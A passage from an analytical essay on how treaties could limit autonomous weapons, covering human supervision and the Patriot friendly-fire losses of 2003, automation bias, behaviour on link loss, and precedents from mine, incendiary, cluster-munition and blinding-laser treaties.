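Changing the camera can make a detector perform much worse. Lenhard and colleagues compared footage of the same flights from two thermal cameras. On pictures from the second camera, a detector trained on the first camera's pictures scored 46 out of 100, while one trained on the second camera's pictures scored 69.

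Retraining can also make a weapon worse at tasks that nobody meant to change. Shaya trained a network on radar images of most vehicle types from a new angle but left out a few types. The network recognised the omitted types from that angle 9% of the time, compared with 22% when it had been trained on no images from that angle. It mostly mistook them for types it had seen from the new angle. An army that updated its weapon with images of new enemy vehicles, but not of new civilian ones, might increase the danger to civilians.

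If the same test requires a new legal review for each change in how a weapon selects targets, a weapon that learned during use would have to stop after each such change until the review was complete. A state that takes its duty to review weapons seriously could hardly allow such learning, even without a treaty that forbids it.

Frequent updates between missions are a harder problem, because an army at war may want new software every week, and a full review could take much longer. Reviewers could approve a standard set of tests in advance, including pictures of civilian vehicles and of everything the software has got wrong before. An update that passed would need only a short review, while one that failed or added a new type of target would need a full one. The testers should keep some of the pictures secret, since engineers who know them all may tune the software to pass without making it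 safer.

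## Supervision, deactivation and self-destruction

Even an autonomous weapon that has passed every test may head for an unlawful strike if circumstances change after a person activates it. Suppose a commander sends one to hunt tanks for an hour in a valley with no civilians, and after twenty minutes a scout reports that refugees have entered. Under Additional Protocol I, attackers must do what is feasible to cancel or suspend an attack once it "becomes apparent" that the target is civilian or has special protection, or that the strike would cause excessive civilian harm. The commander can act on the scout's report only if there is some way to stop the weapon.

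Attackers must also gather information during the attack where feasible, so the words "becomes apparent" do not favour commanders who avoid finding out. The ICRC concludes that designers should enable the user to monitor the weapon, assess the circumstances and deactivate the weapon in time. A commander with a choice of two autonomous weapons may sometimes have to use the one that allows quick intervention.

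### What a supervisor needs

A supervisor needs a picture of what is happening, enough time to understand it, and a control that stops the weapon.

Boulanin and colleagues distinguish supervisors who see the target and its surroundings, in person or by video, from those who see only an abstract symbol on a screen. A supervisor watching video might notice a red cross on a vehicle that the weapon has classed as a troop carrier, while one who sees only a symbol has little to check that classification against.

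A supervisor often has less time to stop a strike than it appears. The delay between a person's decision and the weapon's response can range from milliseconds to minutes. Suppose a drone selects the wrong vehicle and signals its choice ten seconds before it strikes. If the video takes two seconds to arrive and the order to stop takes another two, the supervisor has six seconds to notice the alert, look at the vehicle, recognise the mistake and press the stop button.

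The control should let an operator stop one strike without shutting down the whole weapon. If a ship is under missile attack and one of twenty approaching tracks looks odd, the crew will hesitate to switch off the ship's guns, because that would expose it to the other nineteen.

### Weapons that nobody can recall

If the user cannot intervene, the ICRC would require the weapon to have a self-destruction or self-neutralisation mechanism, with self-deactivation as a backup. The CCW's amended protocol on mines defines all three terms and sets numerical standards for some mines.

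| Mechanism | How it works | What it leaves behind | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-destruction | An automatic device destroys the weapon | Fragments | The explosion may hurt people nearby |
| Self-neutralisation | An automatic device makes the weapon inoperable | An intact weapon containing explosive | Somebody still has to clear it |
| Self-deactivation | An essential part, such as a battery, runs out for good | An intact weapon containing explosive | The exact time is hard to set |

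The backup is useful because a self-destruction device can fail and leave a live weapon on the ground, whereas a battery runs down on its own. A treaty should include the backup, although the ICRC leaves it out of the recommendations at the end of its position paper, which mention only self-destruction or self-neutralisation.

Self-destruction needs more thought for aircraft than for mines, because a drone that blows itself up over a town drops wreckage on the people below. Designers can program the drone to fly to a chosen place first, and Boulanin and colleagues include a return to a specific area among the possible fail-safes.

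According to the ICRC, an autonomous weapon should stop functioning when it no longer serves its military purpose. No sensor can detect that moment, so designers have to use a substitute such as a timer. If the enemy surrenders or refugees arrive twenty minutes into a one-hour mission, the weapon will keep searching for another forty. These mechanisms enforce a time limit and reduce the danger from abandoned weapons, but they do not enable a commander to cancel an attack in response to new information.

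### The Patriot losses of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft and killed all three people aboard. Patriot is a ground-based system that fires missiles at aircraft and ballistic missiles. Hawley (2017) describes its two modes in *Patriot Wars*. In semi-automatic mode, the battery fires only if an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Automatic mode makes Patriot a supervised autonomous weapon.

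Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had studied Patriot since the late 1970s. Patriot's engineers had adapted its automatic mode from Safeguard, a system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where the sky is more crowded and misidentification is more likely. The mode also gave operators few chances to influence an engagement.

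The first loss came at 2.48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, when a British Tornado was returning from Iraq to an air base in Kuwait. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the British inquiry, says that the aircraft had just begun its descent and was at about 18,000 feet. Its flight path now met Patriot's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars.

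The Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol on the radar display indicated an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. Their equipment sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, and received no reply. The crew had about one minute to decide, and they fired. The target was a friendly aircraft, and both airmen aboard died instantly.

The inquiry traced the loss to several problems that existed before that minute began:

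- **Broad criteria.** The programmers had based the classification on anti-radiation missiles from all over the world. The inquiry thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the known threat from Iraq.
- **Failed identification.** The Tornado's identification equipment had a fault, probably a loss of power, that the airmen did not know about. The battery also lacked the codes for a simpler identification signal that all coalition aircraft used.
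- **Isolation.** The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery, so they lacked a wider picture of the airspace.
- **Training.** Patriot crews learned to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, with little practice in recognising false alarms. If this crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed.

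US Central Command attributed the misidentification to the aircraft's failed transponder. It found that the crew had followed existing procedures and had not been negligent, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The crew followed procedures and still shot down a friendly aircraft, which should worry anyone who relies on supervision.

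Commanders then told Patriot units to keep their launchers on standby, so that a battery could remain in automatic mode without being able to fire. Hawley thinks they wanted a second check before any launch. On 2 April, the batteries reported a false ballistic missile track, which investigators later attributed to electromagnetic interference. The officer directing the battalion's fire ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so making a launcher ready allowed it to fire. The system destroyed an American F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

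*Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (The Washington Post, 2004) reports that Central Command gave a different account. In that account, a battery and the command centre both mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile, and seconds later a second battery did too. The matching reports made everyone more confident, and the centre ordered two launches.

Both accounts may be partly right, since Hawley considers the order to ready the launchers equivalent to an order to fire. In Hawley's version, an officer gave an order without realising what the machine would do next. In Central Command's version, people in three places checked the same track and made the same mistake. More supervisors give little protection if they all depend on similar data.

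The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, still judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and none did any damage. The board thought largely automatic operation would suit heavy missile attacks but was poorly suited to this war, in which coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties.

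Those figures show how a crew can have good reason to trust a system in general but not when it raises an alarm. There were two wrongful shootdowns in 41,000 sorties, or about one in 20,000. But the batteries engaged nine real missiles and two friendly aircraft, so nearly one engagement in five was a mistake. A crew deciding whether to fire needed to know the second rate, which nobody could have known before the war.

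The Defense Science Board recommended reliable identification equipment and safe corridors for returning aircraft, as well as more control for operators. Safe corridors and the narrower target profile that the British inquiry favoured are both limits set in advance. Either might have saved the Tornado even if the same crew had made the same decision just as quickly.

### Too much trust and too little

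Michael Vane, the American general in charge of air defence artillery, asked how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". He also worried about their "unwarranted trust in automation", according to Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone*.

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it properly. Boulanin and colleagues report that the more reliable operators believe a system to be, the more their attention shifts to other tasks. Making a weapon more reliable may therefore make its supervisor less effective and less prepared for the rare mistakes that remain.

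Horowitz and Kahn (2024) studied this bias in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants identified aircraft as friendly or hostile and could change their answers after receiving advice, which for some of them came from an AI system. Those with the least experience of AI tended to distrust it slightly. People with a little knowledge tended to rely on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew most. The participants were members of the public, not air-defence crews facing an apparent missile attack, so the experiment cannot show how often a crew would miss an error. It suggests, however, that a short introductory course could leave soldiers overconfident in a weapon.

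Better training would help, especially if it included false alarms. Breaking Defense quotes Hawley's warning that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system". But CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* finds that interface design can contribute to automation bias even among highly trained users such as pilots. *Machine Failing* (2024) connects the Patriot losses and other military accidents to how armed forces develop and buy software. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) argues that the conditions for overseeing a weapon are largely fixed once it is in service. A treaty that requires supervision therefore has to cover design and testing as well as the operator's conduct.

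Supervisors can also trust a machine too little. Boulanin and colleagues cite the *Vincennes*, the cruiser that shot down the Iranian airliner, as a case in which operators relied too little on their system. Telling crews to be suspicious would replace too much trust with too little, so they need to know when to rely on the machine.

People are also unreliable when the decision to fire is entirely theirs. In December 2024, the American cruiser *Gettysburg* fired missiles at two friendly jets over the Red Sea and hit one, whose crew ejected. An investigation found that the captain had "low situational awareness", according to Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025). The missiles were not fired autonomously, but a supervisor who understood the situation as poorly would be a weak safeguard for an autonomous weapon.

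### One supervisor, many weapons

Giving one person several weapons to supervise makes all these problems worse. Suppose each of *N* drones finds a possible target once every ten minutes on average, at random times. The supervisor needs 30 seconds to assess each one, and the drones do not wait. The average demand on the supervisor's time is *a* = 0.05*N*, where 1 means full-time work, and

share of targets that nobody assesses = *a*/(1 + *a*).

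The supervisor misses 20% of the targets with five drones, 33% with ten and 67% with forty. Real targets often appear together, as in a convoy, so the supervisor may miss more.

If the drones strike unless somebody objects, ten drones will attack a third of their targets without any human assessment. If the drones need approval for each strike, they attack only targets that a person has assessed, but the army loses a third of its opportunities to strike. An army under pressure will be tempted to let them strike by default and still describe them as supervised.

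Boulanin and colleagues cite a formula by the robotics researchers Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke for the number of people needed: one for each vehicle, one for each payload, and one safety officer. By this rule, ten drones with one warhead each need 21 people. This is a rule of thumb, and better interfaces might reduce the number, but armies that want swarms partly to save personnel are unlikely to provide close to that many people.

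### Vetoes and fixed limits

Even so, supporters of supervision can argue that a veto protects civilians better than fixed limits because a supervisor can respond to each case. A ten-minute limit would not protect a school bus that stops beside a tank in the fifth minute, but a supervisor might see the bus and call off the strike. A supervisor can also call off a strike out of mercy.

Boulanin and colleagues partly accept this argument, since they want live supervision as well as limits on area and time wherever many civilians are present. The school bus case is a good reason to require a human veto wherever one can work.

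Limits on an autonomous weapon should stay in place even when a human supervisor can veto its attacks, because a veto works best when the limits have already made the supervisor's job manageable. A supervisor watching one small valley for ten minutes can learn where its farms and roads are and stay alert throughout, but no one can do that for a whole province all night. The limits also still protect people when the supervisor is distracted, makes a mistake or loses contact with the weapon.

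### When the link fails

Armies that expect jamming object that a compulsory link to an operator would make their weapons useless. If a drone has to stop whenever it loses contact, an enemy can defeat it with a jammer. A drone that transmits video may also reveal its position.

The ICRC asks for supervision "to the maximum extent feasible", which partly allows for situations where supervision is not possible. But a government could declare supervision infeasible for every weapon that an enemy might someday jam. A stricter rule would require a communications link on any weapon that can reasonably carry one, and require people to supervise the weapon whenever the link works.

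Designers would still have to decide what the weapon does when the link fails.

| Response to losing the link | Military cost | Danger to civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Continue as before | None | Nobody can stop a strike that has become unlawful |
| Hold fire until contact returns | Jamming suspends the attack | Low while the weapon holds fire |
| Return or self-destruct | Jamming ends the mission | Low if the route or crash site is safe |
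| Continue within tighter limits | Jamming reduces what the weapon can attack | Depends on how well the user chose those limits |

The last option is the most promising compromise. For example, a supervised munition might search 100 square kilometres for radars. If it lost contact, it could continue for five more minutes, but only over two square kilometres that a drone had just surveyed. Jamming would then make the weapon less useful but not useless, and would not remove every restriction on it.

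Engineers can also send the order to stop over a separate link from the video. The order needs far less data than video, so it is easier to protect against jamming. The commander who heard from the scout about the refugees could recall the weapon without seeing its video.

### Where limits can replace a link

Tight limits can replace a communications link when little that matters is likely to change between activation and the last possible strike. Armies have long fired shells that nobody can call back. A sensor-fused shell that finds its target within 90 seconds is not very different, nor is a torpedo that searches a small, empty patch of sea for a few minutes. In both cases, the user would seldom learn anything through a link in time to act on it.

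Limits are a poor substitute for supervision when the facts that make a strike lawful can change during the mission, for example if a mobile radar stops beside a school. A short mission does not always help, since soldiers can get off a borrowed bus at any stop and people can step into a city street within seconds. If the user expects to lose contact with the weapon in such cases, the options are to shorten the mission, use another weapon or call off the attack.

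Even in an empty desert, limits on targets and area do not protect a tank crew that has climbed out to surrender. For long missions against crewed vehicles, a treaty could require that the weapon have a working communications link at activation, that its operators have good reason to expect the link to last, and that the weapon automatically hold fire if the link fails.

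## How earlier treaties turned general rules into specific limits

IHL prohibits weapons whose effects the user cannot limit, but two governments can apply that rule to the same weapon and reach opposite conclusions. Since 1907, states have repeatedly agreed on narrower rules that leave less to judgement because they specify a time, a place, a number or a feature of the weapon. The ICRC thinks some of these rules offer "indicative baselines" for autonomous weapons. Mines are the closest precedent, because no person decides when each one explodes.

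### Sea mines in 1907

A contact mine explodes when a ship touches it. An unanchored mine drifts, so the navy that released it cannot predict where it will be the next day or whose ship will hit it. Delegates at The Hague in 1907 wanted to protect peaceful shipping, but they conceded in the preamble to Hague Convention VIII (reprinted in the US State Department's historical records) that it was "impossible to forbid" contact mines.

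They instead required an unanchored mine to become harmless within one hour after the person who laid it lost control of it. An anchored mine had to become harmless as soon as it broke loose, and a torpedo had to do so when it missed.

To write the one-hour rule, the delegates had to identify drifting as the way a mine left its user's control. They then chose a remedy that engineers could build and testers could time, which was a mine that disarms itself. A mine in a two-knot current drifts less than 4 kilometres in an hour, so the time limit also limits the area at risk. Anyone applying the rule has to check only whether a mine disarms itself in time, without having to decide whether it is indiscriminate.

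Other parts of the convention are much harder to check. It forbids laying mines off an enemy's coast and ports with the "sole object" of intercepting commercial shipping, so a navy could comply by claiming that it also aimed to sink warships. Navies that lacked suitable mines had to convert their old ones "as soon as possible", with no deadline.

### Land mines, from limits to a ban

The CCW's *Protocol on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Mines, Booby-Traps* (1996) strengthened a version from 1980. It lets armies use hand-laid anti-personnel mines if the mines disarm themselves on a fixed schedule, or if soldiers mark, monitor and fence off the area to keep civilians out. Soldiers who choose the second option must clear the mines before they leave, unless another state's forces take over the task. If an enemy attack drives them out, they are excused until they regain the area.

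One exception covers mines that throw fragments in an arc of less than 90 degrees. Soldiers may use these without a fence for up to 72 hours if the unit that laid them stays close and keeps civilians away.

Anti-personnel mines scattered by artillery or aircraft must always disarm themselves, because soldiers can hardly fence the area beforehand. At least 90% must self-destruct within 30 days. A backup, such as a battery that runs down, must ensure that no more than one in 1,000 of all the mines scattered still works after 120 days.

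A tester can check these figures, although showing a failure rate below one in 1,000 again takes about 3,000 trials without a failure. If the self-destruction device and the backup fail independently, testing them separately takes far fewer trials. About 30 trials without a failure would support the 10% figure for the self-destruction device, and about 300 would support a 1% failure rate for the backup, which together give one in 1,000. But damp or cold might disable both devices at once, and separate tests would miss that.

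The rule for scattered anti-vehicle mines is much weaker than the one for anti-personnel mines. They need self-destruction or self-neutralisation only "to the extent feasible", and a backup that stops them when they no longer serve their military purpose. The ICRC's proposal for autonomous weapons that nobody can recall closely follows this wording but omits "to the extent feasible". The numerical standard for anti-personnel mines would have been a better model, because a tester can count failures after 120 days.

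Most states soon decided that limits on anti-personnel mines were not enough, and in 1997 they agreed to ban them. A self-destructing mine can still kill a civilian before it destroys itself, and a fence protects civilians only while somebody maintains it. The 1997 treaty forbids states to develop, produce, stockpile or transfer these mines as well as to use them. A ban on possession is easier to check than a limit on use, since an inspector who finds such a mine in an ordinary ammunition depot does not have to find out how the army planned to use it.

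The 1996 protocol covers mines "primarily" designed to be exploded by a person, which might let a manufacturer argue that a mine was mainly meant for vehicles. Austria understood the word only to exclude anti-vehicle mines fitted with devices that explode when someone tampers with them, according to a declaration in the Dutch Treaty Database. The 1997 treaty, reprinted by the National Academies Press, drops "primarily" and states that exception explicitly. A treaty on autonomous weapons could likewise list its exceptions instead of weakening its definitions.

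### Incendiaries, cluster munitions and lasers

The CCW's 1980 protocol on incendiary weapons, reprinted in the ICRC's booklet *Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Certain Conventional Weapons* (2005), limits where armies may use these weapons. Armies may not drop them from aircraft on any military objective within a concentration of civilians. They may use ground-launched ones there only if the objective is clearly separate from the civilians and they take all feasible precautions to confine the fire to it.

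This distinction makes little sense for victims, because a rocket would cause the same burns as a bomb. The protocol also covers only weapons "primarily designed" to start fires or burn people, and expressly excludes smoke and illumination rounds with incidental incendiary effects. White phosphorus can therefore fall outside the protocol when armies use it to make smoke, even though it can burn through skin to the bone. These gaps show the danger of defining a weapon by how it is delivered or what it was mainly designed to do, instead of by its effects.

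The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions limits number and design. A cluster munition is a container that scatters small explosive charges called submunitions, and many of those that fail to explode on landing remain dangerous for years. The treaty bans these weapons but, as the text published by the Parliament of Australia shows, does not count a munition as a cluster munition if it meets all of the following conditions:

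- It contains fewer than ten explosive submunitions.
- Each submunition weighs more than 4 kilograms.
- Each can detect and engage a single target object.
- Each has an electronic self-destruction mechanism.
- Each has an electronic self-deactivating feature.

Sensor-fused shells can meet these conditions. States have therefore already written detailed limits for one type of autonomous weapon, although their main concern was unexploded submunitions.

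An inspector can count and weigh submunitions, but none of the conditions tests their accuracy. The "single target object" condition requires a submunition to aim at something instead of scattering fragments over an area, but the object does not have to be military. A submunition that reliably detected buses could therefore meet all five conditions. Specific limits like these can supplement the duty to distinguish military targets from civilian ones, but cannot replace it.

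The CCW's 1995 protocol on blinding lasers banned a weapon before armies had begun to use it. It prohibits lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently, even if blinding is only one of their combat functions. The blindness must be seriously disabling, which the protocol defines as vision worse than 20/200 using both eyes. A person with such vision cannot read at 20 feet what someone with normal sight can read at 200. Lasers that measure distances or dazzle optical equipment remain lawful even if they blind somebody incidentally, though armies must take feasible precautions against this.

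### Five clauses for autonomous weapons

The limits in these treaties fall into five groups.

| What the rule limits | Examples |
|---|---|
| Target | No mines designed to be exploded by a person |
| Place | No air-dropped incendiaries within a concentration of civilians |
| Time | One hour for drifting sea mines, and 30 and 120 days for scattered anti-personnel mines |
| Number | Fewer than ten submunitions in each munition |
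| Design | Submunitions above 4 kilograms, and no lasers designed to blind |

The clauses in the next table adapt each kind of limit to autonomous weapons. They are illustrations, and the figures are invented.

| Limit | Illustrative clause |
|---|---|
| Target | No one may use an autonomous weapon unless it selects fewer than one in 1,000 of the civilian objects presented to it in the test in the annex. |
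| Place | No one may activate an autonomous weapon whose search area includes any part of a concentration of civilians, unless it can strike only munitions in flight. |
| Time | An autonomous weapon must become unable to strike within one hour of activation, and no more than one in 1,000 may fail to do so. |
| Number | No one may have ten or more autonomous munitions active at the same time. |
| Design | The software that selects targets must be the version that passed legal review, and must not change between activation and strike. |

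An inspector could run the test for a target limit if the state supplied the weapon, but many states would refuse. An enemy could learn from a library of radar signals, for example, which of its radars the weapon can recognise. The state could run the test itself and show inspectors only the results, but they would then have to trust it. After a wrongful strike, a court could easily establish that an army had skipped the test or used a weapon that failed it. If the weapon had passed, the court would still have to ask whether the commander was right to use it in that place.

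For limits on where autonomous weapons may be used, the protocol on incendiary weapons supplies a useful definition of a concentration of civilians, which includes inhabited towns, camps and columns of refugees. Its prohibition needs more adaptation because it forbids making an objective within such a concentration "the object of attack", and the user of an autonomous weapon does not choose the particular objective. The adapted clause therefore applies to the search area, which the user does choose. Its exception for missile defence has a precedent in the cluster munitions treaty, which exempts munitions meant exclusively for air defence.

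A court could often apply this clause using a map and the location of the strike. It would need the mission settings to tell whether the commander had included the town or the weapon had strayed into it. Cases involving refugees on the move would be harder, since no map shows where they are and the court would have to find out what the commander could have known.

The time limit is the easiest clause to check. Engineers can test the timer thousands of times without flying the weapon. If radar operators or witnesses record a launch at noon and a strike at three o'clock, a court has evidence of a breach even if the army withholds its records. The limit runs from activation rather than from loss of control, as the 1907 limit does, because governments could argue over whether a supervisor with a poor video picture still had control.

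A limit on how many munitions one person may have active would be hard for outsiders to enforce. An inspector can count launch tubes but cannot tell how many munitions each person will have active in wartime, and a court would depend heavily on duty records. Tying the limit to a person does prevent a commander from evading it by dividing one large operation into several small ones on paper. The army could still divide the munitions among several officers, but each would then have to answer for a small group of weapons.

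**Design.** The mines protocol requires every newly made mine to carry its country of origin, month and year of production, and serial or lot number. Software can be identified in a similar way by a *cryptographic hash*, a short string of characters calculated from the whole program. Changing even one line of the program produces a different hash. An inspector could compare the hash of the weapon's software with the hash of the version that lawyers reviewed. A match would show that the software was the same, but not that it was good, and the army could install different software after the inspector left.

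National courts are better placed than foreign inspectors to apply several of these clauses, because they can order officers to produce records. The cluster munitions criteria have already entered national legislation. A bill in the Parliament of Canada repeats the limits on number and weight and the three technical conditions almost unchanged. The mines protocol also requires states to set penalties for people who wilfully kill or seriously injure civilians in violation of it. These penalties help only where a government is willing to prosecute its own soldiers.

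### Verification without inspectors

Parties to the mines protocol report each year on matters such as mine clearance and the steps they have taken to meet the technical requirements. They also hold an annual conference and consult each other about problems, but the protocol has no inspectors to check the mines. Much of the public evidence comes from non-governmental sources, notably the *Landmine Monitor*, an annual survey by the International Campaign to Ban Landmines. Its researchers benefit because mines stay in the ground, where people can find and identify them.

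An autonomous drone often destroys itself, so investigators would need other evidence. States could deposit a hash of each software version with a neutral body before using it. The hash would reveal nothing about the program. If another government later alleged a breach, the accused state could show its software to an agreed expert, who would check whether it matched the hash. States could also deposit a hash of the mission's area, end time and number of munitions at each activation.

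This would make it hard to invent an innocent program or a smaller search area after a strike. It would not prove that the deposited software was the software on the drone, unless investigators recovered a memory chip from the wreckage. A state could also refuse to show its software, but a treaty could count that refusal against the state, which would give it a reason to cooperate.

### Where the comparison breaks down

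Replacing the fuses in a million mines takes months of factory work, but an army can update its drones' software overnight. The update may not be visible from the outside, so a clean inspection is weak evidence that the drones will still comply the next day. A new legal review would help only if the state admitted making the change. Treaty drafters should therefore prefer physical limits, such as a small battery or a single warhead, where they can.

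Autonomy is also a function that many weapons can have, rather than a particular device. A state that joins the mine ban can destroy its stockpile of mines, but it can hardly destroy every drone that might run targeting software, because a pilot may also fly the same drone.

States have previously regulated weapons by how they function, though. The mines protocol defines a booby trap as any device or material designed, constructed or adapted to kill or injure that works unexpectedly when a person disturbs a seemingly harmless object. A door, a radio or a toy can become a booby trap, so states could not list every device. They prohibited certain uses of booby traps, such as attaching them to food, corpses or medical equipment. A treaty on autonomous weapons could similarly regulate a drone's autonomous mode without restricting piloted use of the same drone. Compliance would be harder to verify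 than with a ban on possession, since the evidence appears only when somebody uses the weapon.

The earlier treaties also address somewhat different dangers. Limits on the life of mines and submunitions mainly protect people who arrive after the fighting has moved on. An autonomous drone may do all its harm within an hour, so a self-destruction device that would have saved farmers from mines might do little for people on a bus that the drone mistakes for a troop carrier. For autonomous weapons, limits on targets and places have to provide more of the protection.

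The greatest difference between autonomous weapons and the weapons banned earlier may be their military value. The ICRC considers bans on weapons that armies have not yet fielded the most successful kind, and credits the protocol on blinding lasers with preventing suffering before it began. But armies already use autonomous weapons and have strong reasons to want more. A government can also easily give up a weapon that its generals do not much want, so the success of the laser ban is weak evidence that states would accept limits on a weapon they value. JURIST reported that in November 2026 the United States and Russia, neither of which joined the mine ban, also opposed a mandate for a treaty on autonomous weapons.

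The ICRC points out that many earlier rules protect people more strictly than objects, and that these rules have not stopped armies from developing anti-vehicle mines or lasers that damage equipment. An army could comply with a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and still keep its missile defences. This makes the ban easier to accept, though not for an army whose enemy is mainly infantry.

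### Whether the limits held

Compliance with the 1907 convention is hard to measure because the convention applies only if every country fighting in the war has joined it. According to *1907 Hague Convention VIII*, a legal article on the convention's history, it has never strictly applied in any war since. It has still influenced the customary law on sea mines, which binds states whether or not they joined the convention.

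The mine ban has a better record, although recent figures are bad. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) reports that the *Landmine Monitor* for 2026 recorded 6,929 people killed or injured during 2025, the most since 2020. Teknisk Ukeblad's *Mørkt år for minerydding* (2026) reports that at least 1,955 of them died. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines action needed to reinforce ban* (2025) gives 6,279 casualties for 2024, including 1,945 deaths, so recorded casualties rose by about a tenth while recorded deaths hardly changed.

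These totals do not measure compliance directly, because they include people hurt by unexploded shells and bombs. ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) reports 1,891 casualties in Myanmar and 1,602 in Syria in 2025, together half the total. According to Landmine Monitor (2025), neither country has joined the ban. Many of the Syrian victims were returning home after the fighting, so the weapons that hurt them had been used earlier.

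The concentration of casualties in countries outside the treaty does not prove that the treaty caused the difference, because governments that expect to need mines are less likely to join. The ICRC reports a vast decrease in mine victims since 1997, but some of that may come from clearance and from wars ending. Deminers cleared 163 square kilometres and destroyed 115,000 anti-personnel mines in 2025, according to MAG's *2026 Clearing the Mines report out now* (2026). At least 58 states and territories remain contaminated, according to Global Issues' *UN urges adherence to mine ban treaty* (2026).

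American behaviour is better evidence that the ban had some influence. *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026) reports that the United States never joined, but produced no new anti-personnel mines, used them in only one incident, in Afghanistan in 2002, and transferred them only to Ukraine, in 2024. In December 2025, the defense secretary ordered a looser policy that removes geographic restrictions and lets commanders decide when to use "non-persistent" mines, which stop working after a set time. The new policy rejects the ban but keeps part of the older approach of limiting how long mines last.

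Five European countries have left the mine ban because of the threat from Russia. The departures of Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania took effect in December 2025, and those of Finland and Poland followed early in 2026. Poland's was the last, on 20 February, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026). Abramson says no other humanitarian disarmament treaty has had as many exits, and reports that Finland, Lithuania and Poland plan to produce mines again. With the five departures and Lebanon's joining, the treaty has gone from 166 parties to 162.

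The five countries followed the treaty's withdrawal procedure, which requires six months' notice. A state at war may not withdraw, so in July 2025 Ukraine announced that it was suspending the treaty instead. The other parties replied that the treaty does not allow suspension. ABC News reports that the *Landmine Monitor* found Ukraine had been using anti-personnel mines, as had Russia, which has never joined the ban.

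Governments therefore abandoned the ban where they thought they most needed the weapon. Limits on autonomous weapons would probably face the same pressure, especially from countries that expect to fight a larger army under heavy jamming. A treaty could forbid withdrawal during a war, as the mine ban does, but the Baltic states, Finland and Poland left before any war reached them. A longer notice period would help a little, though it might discourage nervous governments from joining.

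Even after leaving the ban, those five countries remain bound by the 1996 Amended Protocol II, so any anti-personnel mines they lay must still disarm themselves or lie inside a monitored fence. The protocol also binds the United States, Russia and China, none of which accepted the ban. Weaker rules can therefore bind states that reject stronger ones or later abandon them. This is a good reason to put the strictest prohibitions on autonomous weapons and the limits on their use in separate protocols, so that a government that leaves one is still bound by the other. Being bound by the weaker rules does not guarantee that states obey them. Russia has used mines widely in Ukraine, and the casualty totals do not show how many of them met the protocol's standards.

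The treaty on cluster munitions is also under strain. In *Key Developments in Humanitarian Disarmament*, Yusupov (2026) reports new risks that states will buy these weapons and that the munitions will spread.

### Old rules and missing weapons

Opponents of specific rules argue that they go out of date. The 1907 convention supports their argument, because it covers only mines that explode on contact. Modern influence mines react to a ship's magnetism, sound or pressure, so the one-hour rule does not strictly apply to them. The convention's drafters expected to revise it. They limited its initial term to seven years and promised to reopen the question six months before that term ended, but the third peace conference, where they might have done so, never met.

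Broader wording can keep a rule from becoming outdated so quickly. The later mine treaties refer to the "presence, proximity or contact" of a person or vehicle, which covers a pressure plate, a magnetic sensor or a camera. A rule that covered every autonomous weapon, whatever its technology, would last longer than one that mentioned only neural networks, which would soon be as outdated as the rule on contact mines. Numerical limits become outdated faster than definitions, so states could put them in a technical annex and review it regularly. At their annual conference, the parties to the mines protocol already discuss new technology for protecting civilians.

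Specific rules sometimes cover weapons that nobody had in mind when writing them. Suppose a missile releases twelve small attack drones, each weighing 3 kilograms. The drones are explosive submunitions under 20 kilograms, and they don't qualify for the exemption because there are more than nine of them and each is too light. The missile is therefore arguably a cluster munition, which countries that joined the 2008 treaty may not use, however accurate the drones are. The rule remains relevant, though a state that thinks accurate drones should be lawful might call this result a mistake.

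A related objection is that listing some prohibited uses implies permission for the rest. If a treaty forbids autonomous weapons in towns, a commander might claim that it allows them anywhere else. The CCW's preamble addresses this by keeping civilians and combatants under the protection of custom, "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience" in cases the treaty does not cover. Under Article 2, nothing in the convention or its protocols detracts from a state's other duties under IHL. The ICRC likewise wants new limits on autonomous weapons to add to existing law rather than replace it. If a treaty on these weapons included such a clause, an attack on a farm outside a town could still be unlawful because it was indiscriminate or disproportionate.

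That answers the legal objection but not the practical one, because designers often build right up to a limit. The cluster munitions treaty defines submunitions as weighing less than 20 kilograms, so a container that scatters fifty unguided 21-kilogram bombs is not a cluster munition under the treaty. A manufacturer facing a one-hour limit on autonomous weapons will probably build one that searches for 59 minutes, and a commander may treat the full hour as safe without considering who lives nearby. This is another reason to combine fixed ceilings with tighter limits that the user sets for each activation.

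## The limits in the Geneva negotiations

In December 2025, the draft under discussion in the CCW's expert group contained some version of every limit the ICRC wants except the ban on targeting people. The report that the group adopted nine months later lacks several of these limits, because the group works by consensus and a few governments would not accept them. Those governments mostly objected that the clauses misstated the law of war or went beyond it.

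### From guiding principles to the December text

The parties to the CCW took up autonomous weapons in 2013, when they asked for an informal meeting of experts, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. In 2019 they endorsed eleven guiding principles, which affirm that IHL applies to these weapons, that people remain responsible for using them, and that the human involvement a weapon needs depends on the weapon and the circumstances. The principles set no limits on targets, area or duration.

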